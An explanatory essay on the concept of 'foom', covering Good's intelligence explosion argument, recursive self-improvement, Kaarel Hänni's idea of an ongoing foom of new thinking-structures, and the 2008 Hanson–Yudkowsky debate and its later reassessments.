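# Foom as an Ongoing Process of Finding New Ways to Think

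## Intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement, foom and takeoff

Foom is an informal word for a very fast rise in the ability of a machine that improves itself. It comes from writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), which also uses three related terms. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. Most writers propose recursive self-improvement as its mechanism, in which each gain adds to the ability to make further gains. Takeoff is the passage of AI from one level of ability, often about human, to a much higher one. People often use these terms interchangeably, and AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, warns that their meanings overlap and sometimes change. The differences matter because some of the terms describe an event with an end and others describe a process that may not have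 one.

### Good's argument

The intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. After giving talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows is very short:

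1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

From this, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

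*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sets Good's passage beside two similar ones from 1966. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. The mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size above which each automaton can build others more complex than itself, in a process that can become explosive. Below that size, the process degenerates.

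Good's three steps seem to establish one round of improvement. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can build, and it is better than people at building machines, then it can build something better than itself. But an explosion takes many rounds, and whether it happens depends on how large each gain is. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can design. Without that premise, the gains can shrink. Suppose that each machine improves on its maker by only half as much as its maker improved on the machine before. Every machine is then better than the last and the line never stops, but the total gain never reaches twice the first gain.

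Good also didn't give a point at which the improvement would stop. Machines could leave people "far behind" whether or not machine intelligence has a limit. J. Storrs Hall, who has written on self-improving AI, argues that if humans could, given enough time, build a mind equal to their own, that mind could then build another at the same level, but it wouldn't follow that either the humans or the machine could improve themselves without limit.

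Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has done more than anyone to develop Good's idea. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks about returns, meaning how much more thinking a machine gets back when it puts its thinking into improving its own thinking. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. With a *k* of 1.0006, its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

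Yudkowsky sketches three cases for AI by analogy. If *k* is below one, the result is a "fizzle", in which each further step in ability takes exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon yields almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above one, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing. An explosion requires a *k* well above one and a short cycle, so that the machine can put its gains back into its own size, speed and algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a general economic speed-up, such as the one modelled by the economist Robin Hanson, in which an economy run by software copies of human brains doubles in size within months although nobody in it is smarter than a human.

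A large *k* describes only how growth goes while it lasts. Fermi's pile ran for twenty-eight minutes, until he shut it down.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, defines it as a general AI that serves as the starting point for recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) defines recursive self-improvement as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms".

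The important part of that definition is that the AI rewrites whatever does the improving. In a June 2008 essay, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky argues that this has almost always stayed the same throughout the history of life. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. (Sex was a rare exception, since it did change how selection works.) Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains are much like those of the first farmers. Whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewire their own brain to obey it. Yudkowsky calls such a fixed layer "protected", and a seed AI would have no protected layer doing the improving.

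Under this definition, human history doesn't count as recursive self-improvement. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, humanity has improved itself enormously over fifty thousand years, but not recursively, because everyone still starts life with the same kind of brain. A wider definition counts any improvement in which each gain adds to the ability to make further gains, whether a system changes itself or builds a successor. Writing and algebra arguably count under this definition, since people used both to invent further ways of thinking.

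On either definition, some self-improvement is not recursive. The standard example is an optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler also looks for faster instructions that do the same job. Since it is itself a program, programmers can run it on its own code. In Yampolskiy's rough figures, the first pass might make the compiler 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gain would be zero. The gains stop because the compiler, though faster, still has only the same optimizations, and it has already applied all of them to itself.

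Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares the compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond. The bond pays $500 a year, which he spends, so his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he had kept reinvesting the payments in more bonds, his wealth would have compounded. Yudkowsky suggests telling the two cases apart by giving the man a windfall and seeing whether his earning power rises as a result. The compiler fails a similar test, because a computer twice as fast would make it finish sooner but leave its output exactly the same.

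Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software along similar lines. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection changes without improving. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, can tune a program's settings, but the easy gains come early and the underlying method rarely changes. A recursively self-improving system has to get "better at getting better". Buying more memory doesn't meet that standard, though engineering a faster kind of memory would.

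Yampolskiy's paper is ambiguous about whether such a system could keep improving forever. He defines the system as one that escapes diminishing returns and makes more substantial improvements over time, which seems to make endless improvement part of the concept. A few pages later, he calls it an open question whether an infinite number of improvements is possible, and allows that an upper bound may limit any such software to a finite number of worthwhile rewrites. The second position is safer, because if the definition required endless improvement, nobody could tell whether a real machine met it, however long they watched.

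In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example. More recently, according to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

### Three meanings of "foom"

The word "foom" imitates a sound, which AISafety.info suggests is the noise one might imagine if a substance instantly expanded to a huge volume. Many writers put it in capitals, which makes it look like an acronym. In July 2011, a reader asked on the discussion page of LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* what the letters stood for. An editor replied that they stood for nothing and that the word was "short hand for a hard takeoff intelligence explosion".

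The origin of the term "foom" is a little uncertain. A commenter on the forum post *Anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* traced it to 19 November 2008, when Hanson published a blog post titled "AI Go Foom", but was not sure whether Yudkowsky had coined it. In that post, Hanson tried to summarize Yudkowsky's position before arguing with it. The post already contains two different ideas. One is that a mind without arbitrary limits that concentrates on improving itself "can probably do so indefinitely". The other is that a single computer might, within a few days, go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

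The second idea, a sudden jump, is what most people now mean by foom. AISafety.info treats the word as more or less a synonym of "hard takeoff". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay critical of the idea, describes a jump from the capability of one human to that of human civilization in days or hours. The word can also refer to a past jump, as in the phrase "our universe has already had its one and only foom" from the subtitle of *The Curve of Capability* (2010).

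Elsewhere, foom is the process behind the jump. Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that when a system's improvements feed back into its power to improve, it should either peter out or "go FOOM". In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he explained why self-optimizing compilers don't go foom. In this usage, the word is a verb for what a feedback loop does when each turn strengthens the next. The loop need not involve a computer. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is an imaginary debate about whether brains will ever amount to much. One speaker predicts "FOOM!" for the moment when brains begin to build on their own earlier results, though that rise took much longer than a few days.

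"Foom" can also refer to a level of capability. At one point in the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local increase in capability, "AI go FOOM", and defined the words separately. "Fast" meant weeks or hours. "FOOM" meant "way the hell smarter than anything else around", and able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. As readers pointed out, this definition is odd because a machine could also reach that level slowly.

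The three meanings don't always apply together. A feedback loop could run for centuries without producing a jump. AISafety.info notes that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary work by human engineers may produce big enough leaps before AI starts improving itself. The answer to "will AI foom?" therefore depends on which meaning the speaker has in mind.

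### Takeoff as a passage between two levels

The meaning of "takeoff" has been more stable. The *AI takeoff* page from LessWrong's old wiki divides takeoffs by speed. In a soft takeoff, a general AI improves itself over years or decades, and in a hard one, over minutes, days or months. AISafety.info defines the terms by how AI reaches superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. A hard takeoff gets there quickly and suddenly, and a soft one gradually. Speed and suddenness are different, since a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast.

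All of these definitions need two levels of AI ability. A forecast that takeoff will last two years means that AI will take two years to get from a lower level, often about human ability, to a higher one. Raising the higher level makes takeoff longer, even if AI progresses in exactly the same way. The definitions don't cover what the AI does beyond that level, just as an aircraft's takeoff doesn't include the rest of its flight.

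For many purposes, it does no harm to ignore whether AI's rise has an end. *Hard Takeoff* grants that physics will probably limit what a machine can do with finite hardware, but sets the matter aside because limits far above the human brain would not change the forecast. Someone worried about the next few years can reasonably do the same. As a result, people writing about how fast AI will rise have had little reason to ask whether it will stop.

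Some readers of the 2008 debate answered Yudkowsky that humanity was already going through a foom. Kaarel Hänni's essay "An Advent of Thought" (2025) uses the word for a process of this kind, one that is under way now and has no natural end. On this view, an intelligence explosion would be a period of rapid improvement within a process that began long before computers and need not stop at superintelligence. The alternative is that learning to think better is essentially complete at some level, and foom is the episode that reaches it. Both views are compatible with the same course of events between human level and superintelligence.

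## What an ongoing foom is

Kaarel Hänni is a researcher who has worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In December 2024 he set out to write one note about thinking for each day of Advent. He fell behind, and published the first eight of twenty-four notes on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2025 as *An Advent of Thought* (2025). He posts there under his first name only, but his list of posts includes one from January 2024 on "computation in superposition", the same subject as a paper that carries his full name, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024).

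The idea of an ongoing foom comes from Hänni's fourth note, *general intelligence is not that definite*, which describes an "ongoing big foom" that keeps gaining new structures to think with. In a footnote, he defines fooming as "becoming better at thinking, understanding more, learning, becoming more capable/skillful". His sixth note, *thinking (ever better) will continue*, defines it more narrowly as becoming smarter, reprogramming oneself, and finding and using new thought-structures. The footnote covers any gain in skill, but the narrower definition requires a new structure. Neither definition mentions machines or a sudden jump. Hänni also argues that the process has no natural end, but someone could accept that a foom is under way without accepting that claim.

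Both definitions rest on Hänni's account of thinking, in which "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use". He admits that this would be circular as a definition. He also warns that people rarely notice themselves doing it. For example, a professional poker player's way of thinking about a hand comes from a great deal of earlier thought, little of which was a conscious search for components.

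Hänni says he is at least 85 percent confident in a typical claim, but he expects a number of the claims to turn out not to make sense. He also says he kept the titles exaggerated to make them crisp.

### Thinking-structures

A thinking-structure can be a concept, a notation, a method, a habit of inference or a procedure for learning. Hänni's examples include textbooks, p-values, peer review and small habits such as asking oneself "was that a reasonable inference?"

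Coining a word is about the simplest example of finding a new way to think. Chess players call it a fork when one piece attacks two others at once, which is good because the opponent can usually save only one of them. A beginner who has never heard the word may still stumble on such a move, but has to work out each time why it is good. A player who knows the word can look for a fork in every position, plan one two moves ahead, or warn a friend about one. Hänni holds that words serve largely for thinking, as well as for passing on information.

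The axiomatic method is a much larger structure. Someone who follows it writes down a few assumptions and accepts only what follows from them step by step, as Euclid did for geometry around 300 BC. People knew plenty of geometry before that, but the method let them ask which assumptions a result depends on. Mathematicians who asked whether Euclid's postulate on parallel lines follows from his other assumptions eventually found that replacing it gives other geometries that are just as consistent. Hänni doubts that anyone before Euclid could have understood the method well except by developing it. Some of the most important facts about it took another two thousand years to find. In 1931, for example, Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list settles every question about the whole numbers.

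Hänni also describes a chain in which each structure supplies the material for the next. It starts with activities such as counting, measuring and sharing out. Later, people treat 2 and 3 as things in their own right, which they can add without having any objects to count. Then they do things to numbers, such as squaring the length of a square's side to find its area. When they treat squaring itself as a thing, they arrive at the notion of a function, a rule that turns one number into another. Mathematicians can add, rescale and differentiate functions, and they can look for an unknown function as they once looked for an unknown number. They can then treat a collection of functions as a space in which each point is a function.

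That last step sounds abstract, but it saves a lot of work. Take the equation *f″* = −*f*, which in suitable units describes a weight bouncing on a spring. Sine and cosine both solve it. Adding two solutions gives another solution, and so does multiplying a solution by a number, so the solutions form a space. It turns out to be a space like a plane, where two directions are enough to reach every point. Here the two directions are sine and cosine, and every solution has the form *a* sin *x* + *b* cos *x*. Someone who looked for solutions one at a time could find thousands and still not know whether a completely different kind existed. (Hänni says that the chain isn't accurate history. It neglects the part that geometry played, and the real development didn't happen in separate steps.)

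The mathematics of such spaces is linear algebra, and Hänni uses it to distinguish thinking *about* a structure from thinking *in terms of* it. New students translate each problem back into something more familiar, or look up a theorem and apply it without much understanding. Given three equations in three unknowns, they eliminate one unknown after another. An expert sees a linear map, a rule that preserves addition and scaling, and asks about its kernel, the set of inputs it sends to zero. Any two solutions of the equations differ by a member of the kernel. So if the kernel contains anything besides zero, the equations have either no solution or infinitely many, and the expert knows this before finding one. The student may be able to state the same theorem but doesn't yet think about problems in terms of it.

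### Four features of the process

An ongoing foom is already under way, gains structures as well as speed, uses the structures it has to search for new ones, and has no principled threshold.

Hänni counts human history as part of the process. People invented every word of the languages they think in, and later added writing, probability and the scientific method. He calls this self-reprogramming and points out that it doesn't require surgery. People can't yet rewire their brains' reward systems, for example, but they can change what those systems reward by enrolling at a school or taking up a game. The brain people are born with has stayed much the same, but Hänni includes what they learn afterwards. He still thinks that creating a system smarter than humanity could matter about as much as the beginning of evolution or of culture.

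Speed alone would not produce the process Hänni has in mind. A program could look for a proof by trying every possible string of symbols, but with thirty symbols there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings that are a hundred symbols long. A computer a billion times faster would still take as long as the original would take to try more than 10¹³⁸ strings. In a comment under *An Advent of Thought*, Hänni notes that such a program would eventually prove anything provable, and that nobody would want to call it generally intelligent. A mathematician gets much further with much less computing, because a good concept rules out most of the strings before anyone tries them. Hänni suggests thinking of such ideas as "compute multipliers", because each lets a mind do more with the same amount of computing. He believes a human is far better at finding good components than a Jupiter-sized computer naively searching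 through programs would be.

The search for structures also has no separate machinery of its own. English speakers can turn "read" into "readable" and "readable" into "readability". A handful of endings therefore supplies new concepts on demand, and earlier speakers had to come up with those endings too. Scientists use peer review and p-values to judge which other ideas to keep. A mathematician who studies a failed proof to see where it broke relies on much the same concepts that went into the proof. Hänni concludes that people's ability to gain thinking-structures develops over time, just as their ability to gain technologies does. An optimizing compiler never gets this far. (The researcher Steven Byrnes objects that a single fixed learning algorithm in the brain may be what finds all these structures.)

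### General intelligence without a threshold

Hänni thinks a loose scale of capability describes minds better than the common view that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, though he has reservations about the scale too. Someone could still set a threshold at a point on the scale, a pace of improvement, or a list of structures that a mind must use, but the choice is difficult. Language, writing and algebra each changed what people could think, but making any one of them the threshold looks arbitrary, because each arrived in the middle of a process that had long been gaining structures and continued to gain them. Setting the threshold beyond what anyone has reached would mean that no living person has general intelligence.

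Hänni argues that the ability to take on new structures is no more definite than the rest of thinking, so gaining it doesn't mark a clear point at which a mind becomes generally intelligent. The ability draws on many structures and keeps developing, and people use it all the time in ordinary thinking, for example when they look for a clearer way to express an idea.

His argument makes a sharp line through the stock of structures look unlikely, but two things can differ a great deal without a sharp line between them. A heap of sand is different from three grains, even though nobody can say how many grains make a heap. Von Neumann's critical size for automata is a better candidate for a threshold than any single structure, because it isn't arbitrary: it depends on whether the process can keep itself going. If thinking has a similar critical point, humans probably passed it long ago. It would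 mark the start of the ongoing foom, not a later point at which intelligence became general.

Some researchers define intelligence using mathematical ideals. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Solomonoff induction predicts what comes next by considering every program that fits the data so far and giving more weight to the shorter ones. AIXI is an imaginary agent that uses predictions of this kind to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can calculate any of these exactly, so these researchers may describe a real mind as a "computable approximation" of one of them, and intelligence as the thing that all minds approximate.

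Hänni compares this to calling some theorem an approximate grand formula for mathematics. One of his examples is file compression. A practical compression program uses a finite collection of ideas, which he regards as a vanishingly small part of what ideal compression would use. For example, a short program can print a million digits of pi, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. An ordinary compression program, which looks mainly for repeated strings and common characters, saves some space because there are only ten different digits, but almost none beyond that. Compressing them further would take another idea. Calling the program an approximation of ideal compression doesn't tell us which ideas it uses.

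Hänni thinks the same is true of minds. He imagines setting an "approximate universal prediction algorithm" to work on weather data. The process might look like humans evolving, doing philosophy and physics, inventing computers, and eventually writing good weather simulations. The word "approximation" leaves out nearly everything interesting about how that works. Hänni allows that comparing a real mind with an ideal sometimes helps. For instance, researchers can measure how far a system's predictions fall short of the ideal. That would give them a scale, but they would still have to choose where on it general intelligence begins.

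Human intelligence already exists, which might suggest that it is finite and definite. Hänni accepts that present-day humanity probably has a finite description, though a very long one, but he thinks understanding a thing is usually much harder than specifying it. For example, a cube is easy to picture, but it is less obvious that its 24 rotations match the 24 ways of rearranging four objects. Seeing why takes a further idea, which is to watch what each rotation does to the cube's four long diagonals. The gap between specifying and understanding grows when the thing keeps changing. Someone with a list of every atom's position and momentum at the start of evolution wouldn't know from it what evolution would be doing billions of years later.

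In *thinking (ever better) will continue*, Hänni calls superintelligence even less definite than general intelligence, because he expects intelligence never to stop developing. But he accepts one natural threshold, the creation of an artificial system smarter than humanity, and thinks people should give it a great deal of attention. That threshold depends on how capable humanity is at the time, so it would have been lower in 1700.

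Hänni admits in a footnote that there is "a unity to being good at things", which is in some tension with his view. If thinking draws on a great variety of structures, one might expect a good mathematician to be no likelier than anyone else to make a good lawyer. But psychologists have found since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Hänni doesn't resolve the tension. Shared structures could explain some of this unity, since language, arithmetic and the habit of checking one's inferences help with almost everything. People may also differ in how quickly they pick up structures of any kind. That would explain more, but it suggests a common underlying ability, which fits his view less well.

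### Hard cases

Suppose a mind starts to run ten times faster and changes in no other way. By the footnote's definition it has foomed, because it can do more in a day and so is more capable. By the narrower definition it hasn't, because it has no new structure, although it may soon find some. Hänni's remarks support both answers, so it is unclear whether this counts as a foom. He emphasizes new structures, but in his reply to Byrnes under *An Advent of Thought* he writes that the question to ask about a system doing mathematics is how quickly it can prove things. By that test, running ten times faster is a large gain.

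Whether learning counts as fooming depends on whose thinking one is asking about. A student who learns long division from a teacher gains a structure and so is fooming, but humanity gains no new structure, since it already had long division. In the same reply, Hänni says he could see an argument that much of the learning most people do is close to copying structures from others, and that pure copying should be finite. A student who had copied everything other people know would have nothing left to copy. For humanity as a whole, copying matters mainly because it gives more people the means to find something new.

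It is less clear whether biological evolution is part of the ongoing foom. Evolution produced the structures that a newborn learns with, and Hänni lists it with individual humans and humanity among the things that have searched for structures of thinking, though he says it can hardly even invent wheels. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, evolution's way of searching has changed very little, so it makes little use of the structures it finds to search for more. It may be better to say that evolution supplied the foom's first materials than to call it an early part of the process, though Hänni's wording allows either.

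If a chess program gets stronger because its owner buys a faster computer, which lets it look more moves ahead, it is like the faster mind. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a different case because it improved by playing millions of games against itself. It learned patterns for judging positions, perhaps including something like the fork, and it seems fair to call those patterns structures. But they concern only the game, and AlphaZero can't use them to change how it learns. It became more skilful, which is enough to satisfy the footnote, but it didn't get better at finding new ways to think. If human players study its games and take up its ideas, those ideas become part of a larger process that can build on them.

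Taken literally, the footnote covers all learning, since it includes the word "learning". In that case a foom has been under way since the first animal learned anything, and the claim that one is ongoing is not very informative. Hänni's reasons suggest a narrower reading. He treats gaining understanding and self-reprogramming as roughly the same thing, because figuring out a lot fairly quickly takes a lot of self-reprogramming, and vice versa. That is plausible for large amounts of learning but not for small ones, since someone can memorize a phone number without changing how they think.

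It seems best, then, to count a piece of learning as part of the ongoing foom to the extent that it changes how later thinking is done. By that measure, the phone number counts for almost nothing. Place-value notation, in which a digit's position shows whether it stands for units, tens or hundreds, counts for a lot because people have used it in so much later arithmetic and science. Most learning falls in between, and Hänni gives no rule for how much change is enough.

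## The foom argument of 2008 and how it differs

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether a single AI could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. They exchanged opening posts in June, debated at length from November, and later collected the posts in a book. Both expected growth to become much faster than it is today. They disagreed about where the growth would come from, and much of that disagreement was about how much a new way of thinking is worth.

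### Folding the graph in on itself

Yudkowsky's June post is about optimization, which here means any search for things that work well, such as natural selection or human engineering. He asks the reader to picture a graph with search effort on one axis and the quality of the results on the other. He argues that through each long stretch of Earth's history, the effort stayed about constant because natural selection and the human brain, his "protected" layers, hardly changed. Results still came faster and faster, since one discovery often puts another within reach. He compares this to someone jumping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the jumper's legs never get stronger. Occasionally an invention such as sex or science improved the search itself a little, and progress sped up.

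An AI that could rewrite itself completely would turn its results into more search effort. Yudkowsky calls this folding the graph in on itself. Even if the curve relating search effort to results kept its shape, progress over time would look completely different. The AI would have to be fairly capable to begin with, because a weak one would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

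Yudkowsky used this argument against Hanson's method of forecasting, which extrapolated from the speed-ups that came with farming and industry. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years. But he saw no reason to apply the same estimate to a self-rewriting AI that thought millions of times faster than people.

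In late November, Yudkowsky listed several things that can make progress jump. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) covers the three in its title. In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and records led to writing. Yudkowsky guesses that something similar happened between apes and humans, with each mental improvement making another more useful. This would not have required natural selection to speed up.

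A cycle repeats a step, using each output as the next input. The example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is Fermi's reactor, where one more layer of uranium can turn a chain reaction that dies away into one that keeps growing.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, and later a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually their special cases cover nearly everything they meet, and general addition would no longer help them survive. Someone who understands addition doesn't need these separate abilities. Calculus similarly made problems easier to solve in physics and in many other subjects that Newton wasn't thinking about.

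The next day's post, *Recursion, Magic* (2008), added recursion, in which an improvement also improves whatever is making the improvements. A computer mouse is a weak example, because it may help an engineer design a better mouse, but most of the work still depends on the engineer. Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if each click had raised the user's IQ by one point.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

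A recursive process can still fade out. *Recursion, Magic* gives the example of a compiler that has more ways of speeding up programs than it has time to try. If it makes itself 20 percent faster, it can try more of them on the next pass. If each pass adds a fifth of what the previous one did, the total speedup reaches 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never gets past 25.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky examined how quickly the gains shrink, under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment". In the fizzle, the most pessimistic of his three cases, work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting it raises the total return to 6.915, and reinvesting again leaves the total unchanged to three decimal places.

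The length of each cycle matters as much as the return. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, as fragments of split atoms decayed. The reaction needed these late neutrons to keep growing, so it took two minutes to double. According to Yudkowsky, if the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory would be more like Fermi's reactor, and one that could rewrite its software in an afternoon would be more like the faster reactor.

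Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that each gain in intelligence was not much harder than the last. He also points out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, so human history may understate what an AI could do.

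He admits that this account of evolution is very oversimplified. It still counts against the most pessimistic case, at least up to the human level, because a blind search kept finding better brains without slowing down dramatically. It is much weaker evidence about the steps beyond the human level, which could be harder. Being able to change one's own algorithms also helps only if one knows which changes to make.

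### Hanson's case for many small pieces

Hanson opened the November debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He then described the closest real case he knew. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart understood very early what computers could do for a team like his, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become unusually productive, even at making tools.

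Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, since a computer might have made his team 10 percent better at the relevant work. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made office workers only 10 percent more productive, even at creating better computer tools. He replied that he was counting only improvements that people could reinvest in further improvements.

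Hanson also doubted that one team could keep its discoveries to itself. In the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, he listed conditions that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can learn from one another. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form of life, but no group gained that kind of dominance from farming or industry. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

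Hanson replied that the graph argument ranked the causes of growth in the wrong order. He called Yudkowsky's theory "meta-level determinism" because it gives most weight to changes in whatever does the searching. If the theory were right, the beginning of human culture should have been a far bigger event than farming or industry. But by Hanson's estimates, all three raised growth rates by similar amounts. He also didn't think that writing or scientific thinking had caused the later two. Few early farmers could write, and their writing did little to improve their crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places before industry without achieving much, and he guessed that industry needed an economy large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

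Yudkowsky responded that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. He argued that farming mattered because it fed more people who could think, and later because it supported specialists and led to writing. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost anything that makes a society richer will eventually help its members think.

Hanson's most important objection is that a system with full power to change itself may lack the wisdom to make useful changes, which he thinks would have to come from a large stock of particular knowledge. The human lead over chimpanzees seems to suggest otherwise, since a modest change in brains had enormous effects. But Yudkowsky recalled in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that Hanson regarded this lead as a one-time gain, which came from people becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture.

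Both men therefore think new thinking-structures drive progress, but Yudkowsky gives most weight to a few very general ones and Hanson to a great many specific ones. For example, an engineer designing a bridge uses calculus, which also works for rockets and interest rates, but also needs specific knowledge about steel, soil, wind and how earlier bridges failed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, which records his later views, Hanson says that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones and that intelligence is probably no exception. He suggests that academic fields give a misleading impression because people often simplify them to a few essential ideas, whereas living things and industry progress through many small improvements.

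### Eurisko

The debate had one historical test case, Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. The program worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some were about particular tasks, such as designing a fleet of spaceships for the war game Traveller. Others worked on heuristics, including themselves, to propose new ones. For example, Eurisko started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes".

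This was hard because a change to a computer program usually breaks it. According to *Recursion, Magic*, most of the conceptual effort went into writing the heuristics in a form that Eurisko could usefully modify. Eurisko became Traveller champion without having played a human before, and Lenat also used it to design computer chips.

But Eurisko's improvements led to fewer and fewer further improvements, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad heuristics. Yudkowsky called Eurisko more recursive, in one important sense, than humans or natural selection, because it could change even the rules by which it changed its rules. He thought it stalled because it lacked insight. It made changes blindly or by following simple procedures, without a general understanding of where to look.

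Lenat concluded instead that programs like Eurisko learned slowly because they knew so little, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on it. Hanson defended the project in a post of 1 December 2008, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions. He summed up Lenat's lesson as "architecture is overrated", where architecture means a system's basic design. Hanson added that if Lenat was right, a foom that depended on better architecture was less plausible.

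Cyc never became the general AI that Lenat hoped for, but that doesn't prove Yudkowsky's explanation of Eurisko. Eurisko had neither much knowledge nor much insight, so we can't tell from its failure which it needed more. Its failure does show that a system can find new structures and use them to search for others, as in a small ongoing foom, and still come to a stop.

### What each man has said since

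The two men debated in person in June 2011 and returned to the argument in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. This program learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players after three days. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because the program played better without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being no threat to professionals to being far better than them. People achieved this by simplifying and improving the design, so progress that looked like foom did not require self-improvement.

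Hanson replied within days that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool. Computers had long been better than people at sorting lists, for example, and that had not brought general AI close. Most real problems, he argued, needed complicated combinations of such tools. He thought progress averaged over all domains had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries. He suggested that the best evidence would be the complexity of broad, capable systems once they existed.

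By 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had contradicted Hanson even more than he had expected. In a chat that September, which his institute, MIRI, later published, he said he had been surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required" for systems that generalize, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. He could now imagine ordinary scaling taking AI to the human level or somewhat beyond before any foom began, and AI staying in that range for a while. He still expected an AI well above humans in every respect to foom. One anonymous participant was less sure, and suggested that such an AI might find only marginal improvements because existing learning algorithms could already be close to the best possible.

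The same month, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed what had gone wrong with the earlier forecast. Yudkowsky said that his arguments about self-improvement might still be true, but that other things "happened first on our timeline". He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how a general AI could go much further, not how AI would first reach human-level generality. Ngo objected that the original argument relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. If that assumption was false, he thought, the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that it would have been better to state the assumption.

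*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the smaller predictions both men made and found that Hanson had probably done a little better, though the result depends on how much weight each topic gets. Large language models support parts of both positions. They use a fairly simple design across a huge range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, and their breadth makes Hanson's estimate of centuries look far too long. But they also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so Lenat and Hanson were right that content matters a lot, even if nobody had to enter it by hand.

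Hanson still forecasts a change across the whole economy. In a more recent statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a roughly decade-long transition some time in the next few centuries. After that, the world economy might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

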